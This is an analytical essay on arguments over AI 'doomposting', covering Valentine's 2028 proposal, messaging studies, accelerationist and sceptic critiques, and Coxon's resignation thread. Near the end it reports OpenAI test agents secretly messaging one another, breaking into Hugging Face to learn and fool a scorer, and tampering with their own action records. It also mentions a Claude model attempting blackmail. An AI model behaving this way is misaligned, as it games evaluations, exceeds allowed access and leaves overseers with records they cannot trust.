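Valentine (2025) made the argument more carefully in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, granting that the theory might be wrong and proposing a time to check. If the world reached 2028 and the situation felt "basically like it does today", Valentine wrote, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell a share if it falls to a set price, because they don't trust themselves to decide calmly later.

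Valentine suspected that talk of doom works like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air by the 1970s, then the millennium bug and the Mayan calendar, and responded to each new prediction with "This again." Valentine also thought that frightening people into action makes sense when a house is on fire and everyone has to get out immediately. If the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, fear exhausts the occupants without making them any safer.

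Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong date. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so about 80% of the predictions on record would be consistent with a quiet 2028. Valentine hadn't known this, and said almost everything they heard was about the next few years. Habryka agreed that the coverage was biased towards very short timelines and expected this bias to cause trouble later.

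Valentine also wondered whether *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, gave an early date to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He had since moved to a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that if nothing terrible has happened by 2028, that is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but very weak evidence about how dangerous it will be. Several people asked why anyone should wait until then to relax. One called "sprinting now and chilling in 2028" exactly the wrong policy, arguing that it makes more sense to rest while the danger is far off and work harder as it approaches. Valentine agreed, and explained that chilling out immediately hadn't seemed like a real option.

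Another difficulty is that the proposal contains two different tests. The first is whether 2028 feels like mid-2025, and AI has advanced so far since mid-2025 that hardly anyone is likely to say it does. The second, later in the post, is whether people see "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". That could easily be true in January 2028, but it would also be true if a real catastrophe were still a few years off. Valentine asked commenters what they would expect to see if the gloom came mainly from emotional distress. One of the better answers was that people would obsess over arrival dates far more than the dates matter for deciding what to do. But that would only show why some people enjoy the subject, and they could still be right about the danger even if they were drawn to it for bad reasons.

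### What readers report

Nearly everyone in these arguments assumes something about how readers react, but the reactions readers report vary widely. One commenter on "Death With Dignity" wrote that the post, together with a technical report, had convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve alignment themselves, and that they had set aside four days for it. Another said they could no longer leave the problem to the experts. A third said the post had brought them to tears, and a reader in another thread had been "spiraling" over Yudkowsky's writings and was "paralyzed by the fear".

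One person reported that they read Yudkowsky's essay at 21, went through what they called an existential hell, and by 24 were calmer and working on AI safety. A survey would have counted this reader as harmed in the first month and as a recruit three years later.

These accounts show that both reactions happen, but not which is more common. People who lost interest or couldn't face the subject mostly don't come back to a forum to say so. One commenter's brother decided not to worry about AI partly because Yudkowsky seemed alarmist and "culty", and his reaction is recorded only because the commenter mentioned it. Nobody can know what the new recruits would have done after reading a more hopeful post. A commenter on "Here's the exit" suggested an experiment that would give two groups the same research problem, put one in "doom mode" and the other in "sober mode", and compare their progress.

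### What experiments have found

The closest experiments are about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the bleak ending. This suggests that some people protect themselves from a hopeless message by disbelieving it, but the sample was small and the study measured belief rather than action.

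A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2024), did measure action. It tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, which presented the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But when participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted, none of the 11 interventions made them do more of it, and several made them do less. If AI posts work the same way, a gloomy post could spread widely and make its writer think it had roused people, without getting them to do any more work.

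Cheerful messages can backfire too. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found that telling people about progress in cutting carbon emissions weakened their motivation to help, because the risk seemed smaller. This finding fits tcelferact's request better than a demand for optimism, since a writer can suggest something to do without pretending that the danger has shrunk.

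*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. The experiments measured concern, not whether anyone acted on it.

None of these four studies tested doomposts. The climate messages were frightening, but a message can be frightening without saying that all effort is useless, and AI_WAIFU and tcelferact mainly object to the claim of uselessness. A direct test would give all participants the same forecast about AI, add "nobody is going to stop it" for half of them, and check some weeks later who had called a representative, changed their work or stopped reading about AI.

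## How accelerationists and sceptics use the charge

AI_WAIFU and tcelferact complained about doomposts because they wanted people to do something about AI risk. Most outsiders who make the complaint think the risk is small or imaginary. Accelerationists expect AI to be enormously powerful and good for humanity, so they treat doomposts as sabotage. Sceptics think companies exaggerate what AI can do, and they treat doomposts as free advertising. The two complaints need separate answers, because the same posts are unlikely to both hold the industry back and sell its products.

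### "Doomers" and "decels"

The best-known figures in e/acc are Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its supporters' stock insults are "doomer" and "decel". According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, "decel" is short for "decelerationist" and presumably a play on "incel", internet slang for a man who resents being involuntarily celibate. Supporters use "doomer" to mock someone's forecast or mood and "decel" to mock the policy they want, so a cheerful person who only wants safety tests before release can be called a decel.

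Andreessen has a moral reason for the hostility. In his 2023 manifesto he called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", and 404 Media reported that he described regulating it as a form of murder. Someone who believes AI will save lives will see delaying it as letting people die, and so has good reason to be angry about posts that frighten voters into slowing it down. In May 2026 he discussed public fears about unemployment and surveillance on Joe Rogan's podcast, and argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

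Critics of e/acc say that its supporters treat progress as inevitable. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argues that this makes debate look pointless and teaches people that they have no real say in the future. If that description is fair, the most fatalistic accelerationists and the most despairing doomposters both believe that nobody will stop AI development, though the accelerationists welcome it.

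In May 2026, the blogger Aella announced on X that applications were open for PLZDONTKILLUS, a month-long, all-expenses-paid residency for people who worry about AI and like making videos. Clarke quotes the replies in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. Andreessen wrote that the "inner party" of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and that its outer party was young people who believed the propaganda and ruined their lives. The terms come from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the Inner Party rules and the Outer Party does the administrative work. Verdon accused the doomers of building "psyop factories" and predicted "mass anxiety that is more dangerous than the AI products themselves".

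Andreessen's reply is about money and motives, but he named no funder. Verdon's worry about anxious readers is more reasonable, and tcelferact had a similar one. But Verdon also compared the anxiety with the danger of the products. That comparison requires estimating how dangerous the products are, which is what the people he was attacking wanted to discuss.

Clarke thinks accelerationists sound unhinged, though he would pick them over the doomers "every time". He argues that every technology this powerful has killed people. The printing press set off religious wars, and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities even though the world has so far been lucky with them. Accelerationists who believe their claims about AI's power should therefore expect many deaths on the way to the good future, and Clarke thinks the public notices when they don't seem to care.

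Some accelerationists have their own forums. The Latin Times (2025) describes Reddit's r/accelerate as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity, and mentions no rule about doomers. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a directory page that omits the communities' names, lists another community, with 30,911 members, whose description begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" A third, with 125 members, also bars neutrals.

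The pro-AI subreddit r/accelerate made the news for banning enthusiasts. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that moderators banned more than 100 people who thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed chatbots for flattering them.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The best argument from this side is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote it for the website of Mechanize, the AI company they co-founded. They acknowledge their stake in the outcome in their opening line, where they write that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

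Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that current training methods produce AI systems with strange preferences of their own, and that a powerful enough system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how current methods work should predict something about current systems, though they don't require evidence from a superintelligence that kills people. In the chapter that makes the main case, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, a longer story about an invented AI called Mink, and almost no research.

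The book's online appendix lists real incidents. One Claude model tried blackmail, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. Barnett and colleagues reply that such incidents are rare and show recognisably human vices, which fits badly with a theory of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness proves little because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

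They also attack the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception and ice cream, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target just as unpredictably. But natural selection can only change genes, which hold far less information than a brain does, while gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like a child's upbringing, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably grow up to agree.

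The last main claim Barnett and colleagues dispute is that humanity gets only one try, because a system strong enough to kill everyone can't be corrected afterwards. They expect a long period before then in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, will be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and people will be able to find and fix their faults. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

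Someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter answered that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. The commenter said there are reasons to expect the worst behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it early in a laboratory, people dismiss the setup as a toy. Another commenter called the word "alien" a red herring, arguing that if one ordinary human became superintelligent, that could easily end in disaster too, since that person would want things the rest of us don't.

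This second reply seriously weakens the point about human vices. The cookie analogy is also weaker than it looks, because we know a great deal about why co-workers bake and very little about what happens inside a neural network. The charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides, since nobody can test in advance whether patching will still work on a system that can resist it.

Still, the essay weakens the book's case for near-certainty. If a theory fits both friendly and unfriendly chatbots, seeing either kind is no reason to be nearly certain of it. This is a much stronger objection to a writer who says everyone will die than to one who says there is a 10% chance.

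### "Doom trolling" and "doom marketing"

Sceptics mostly aim the charge at the companies. Cal Newport wrote his "doom trolling" essay, which is chiefly about Anthropic, in response to "When AI builds itself", a report about AI coding agents that improve themselves until people can't control them. Newport, who made the same case in the *New York Times*, argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the other labs. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders.

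Newport's evidence is what the companies publish. He has no internal document showing that anybody is faking, and no figures for the damage he says they have done to the mental health of tens of millions of people. He also doesn't seriously consider that a company might sincerely fear the technology and think a less careful rival would build it anyway. He mocks that belief, which is very convenient for a company but can still be sincere. His better response is to demand that such a company work to stop the other labs, because anyone who says the race is the problem should be able to show what they are doing to end it.

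Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, which explain the benefits of their products and say they don't intend to cause a catastrophe. One of his readers cited the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew about a grave risk and hid it. Another replied that AI companies are doing the reverse. That is true, but it makes Newport's remedy look risky, because executives who privately feared a catastrophe could follow his advice about publicity, keep building, and leave the public knowing less than it does now.

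Other sceptics agree about the motive. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. Tenbarge calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. When she shared a sceptical thread, she got many messages, some from people who couldn't see what an industry gained by saying it was working towards human extinction. Merchant's answer is what he calls "doom marketing", the idea that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that investors, customers and governments all want powerful things. The theory is plausible, but to test it, someone would have to find out whether frightening statements bring in money, and whether that gain outweighs the lost trust and new laws they lead to.

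### Jacob Coxon's thread

Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 is the best test of these complaints, because nearly everyone made one about it. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his prediction that systems could soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and acquire real power and resources. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", a line quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

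The thread reached well beyond people who follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) describes an arts reporter asking her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". No AI warning had reached that chat before in all her time covering the subject.

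People were ready to hear it, for reasons that have little to do with whether Coxon was right about extinction. A separate Fortune (2026) article on why the thread spread points to public anger about data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Merchant adds that AI companies are richer and more familiar than in 2023, when their chief executives gave similar warnings and were easier to dismiss as eccentrics.

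The tech journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted proof of specific negligence, so that somebody could correct it, and thought that general alarm would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Forlini pointed out that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass, and had shared no emails or screenshots. He mainly asked other researchers to think about what they were building and perhaps "call for different conditions", a request that people outside the field can't act on.

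How damaging this is depends on which of Coxon's claims is at issue. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The right evidence for that is other people in the same job saying so, and plenty did. Merchant reports that researchers still working at Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it, and that two more AI employees quit and joined in. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. This support shows that the fear is sincere and common, at least among those who spoke up, but not that it is correct.

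Coxon also said that neither company was acting responsibly. Lorenz and Forlini are right about that accusation, since a charge of misconduct needs an example. But Coxon's claim that AI could kill us all is about systems that don't exist yet, so no screenshot could settle it. It needs an argument about how such systems would behave, which the critics who asked for receipts didn't ask for.

The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Forlini gave him credit for this, and also thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other nervous researchers to speak. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic might profit from the thread whatever Coxon wanted, but having its head of alignment science announce that there was no plan would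 be an odd way for a company about to sell shares to the public to seek that profit.

### A documented warning

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks before Coxon resigned, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a very different kind of warning, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports their findings about the break-in. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

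They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered how to message each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could fool it.

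Wijk and colleagues also set out the limits of their work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but they say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note. They didn't examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and they warn that some of their timings are reconstructions. A reader who doubts a number can trace its source, which isn't possible with a phrase like "gambling with our lives".

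The findings pose problems for every side of the argument. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating on tests as one of the more plausible risks, and no agent was plotting to kill anybody, so the findings support them on that point. But at least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some successful, small-scale fakery. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but a company that makes AI safe by finding problems as they occur and fixing them needs records it can trust.

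Merchant says AI does such things because people have "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to. People built the test and failed to seal it, but nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical.

Newport concedes more in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model the goal and the current situation, carries out the next step the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He thinks they become hazardous when someone gives them hacking tools, removes the model's safeguards, drops most checks on their actions and leaves them running unsupervised for days.

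Newport still doesn't believe that these agents could become superintelligent, but he wants companies to stop making this type more powerful. Many of the people whose rhetoric he calls deranged would probably support that request. He says, without giving figures, that stopping would cost the companies almost no revenue. He also seems to have changed his mind about motives. In this essay he describes the people at Anthropic as believers in a dangerous ideology, whereas "doom trolling" had left open the possibility that they were cynics.

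One of the investigators also published a personal post about the incident in Planned Obsolescence, with a subtitle calling it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". An opponent could easily call that line doomposting, but would have trouble saying the same of the transcripts. The careful report may have helped the vague thread spread, since Forlini thinks news of the break-in was one reason the public took Coxon seriously.

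### What the label can prove

Most complaints about doomposts would still apply if the posts were true, so they don't show that the posts are false. A true warning can frighten people, make money for somebody or come from a writer who enjoys gloom. It can also be vague or leave readers with nothing to do, but those are fair criticisms because the writer can fix them. Coxon could have met half of Forlini's objections with one more paragraph.

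A writer's motives matter when a post relies on trust. Coxon asked readers to take his word about what his colleagues feared, so it was reasonable to ask whether he stood to gain. Motives matter much less when the writer gives an argument that anyone can check, such as the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, which is equally good or bad whether the person making it lives on grants or runs an AI company.

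People who worry about AI use labels too. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, a reply to the sceptics in *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". That at least recommends an action, but the word "deniers" gets its force from climate politics, where the scientific evidence is much more settled. Like "doomer" when used against Yudkowsky, it does not address Newport's arguments.

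On LessWrong, one user worried that the fight with e/acc was turning into a culture war and that their own side was becoming tribal too, mostly on Twitter. The user suggested correcting bad arguments against e/acc as readily as bad arguments against AI safety. Someone replied that the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television, showed why the movement needed calm spokespeople. A third user downvoted that reply, even though its conclusion might be right, because a film isn't evidence.
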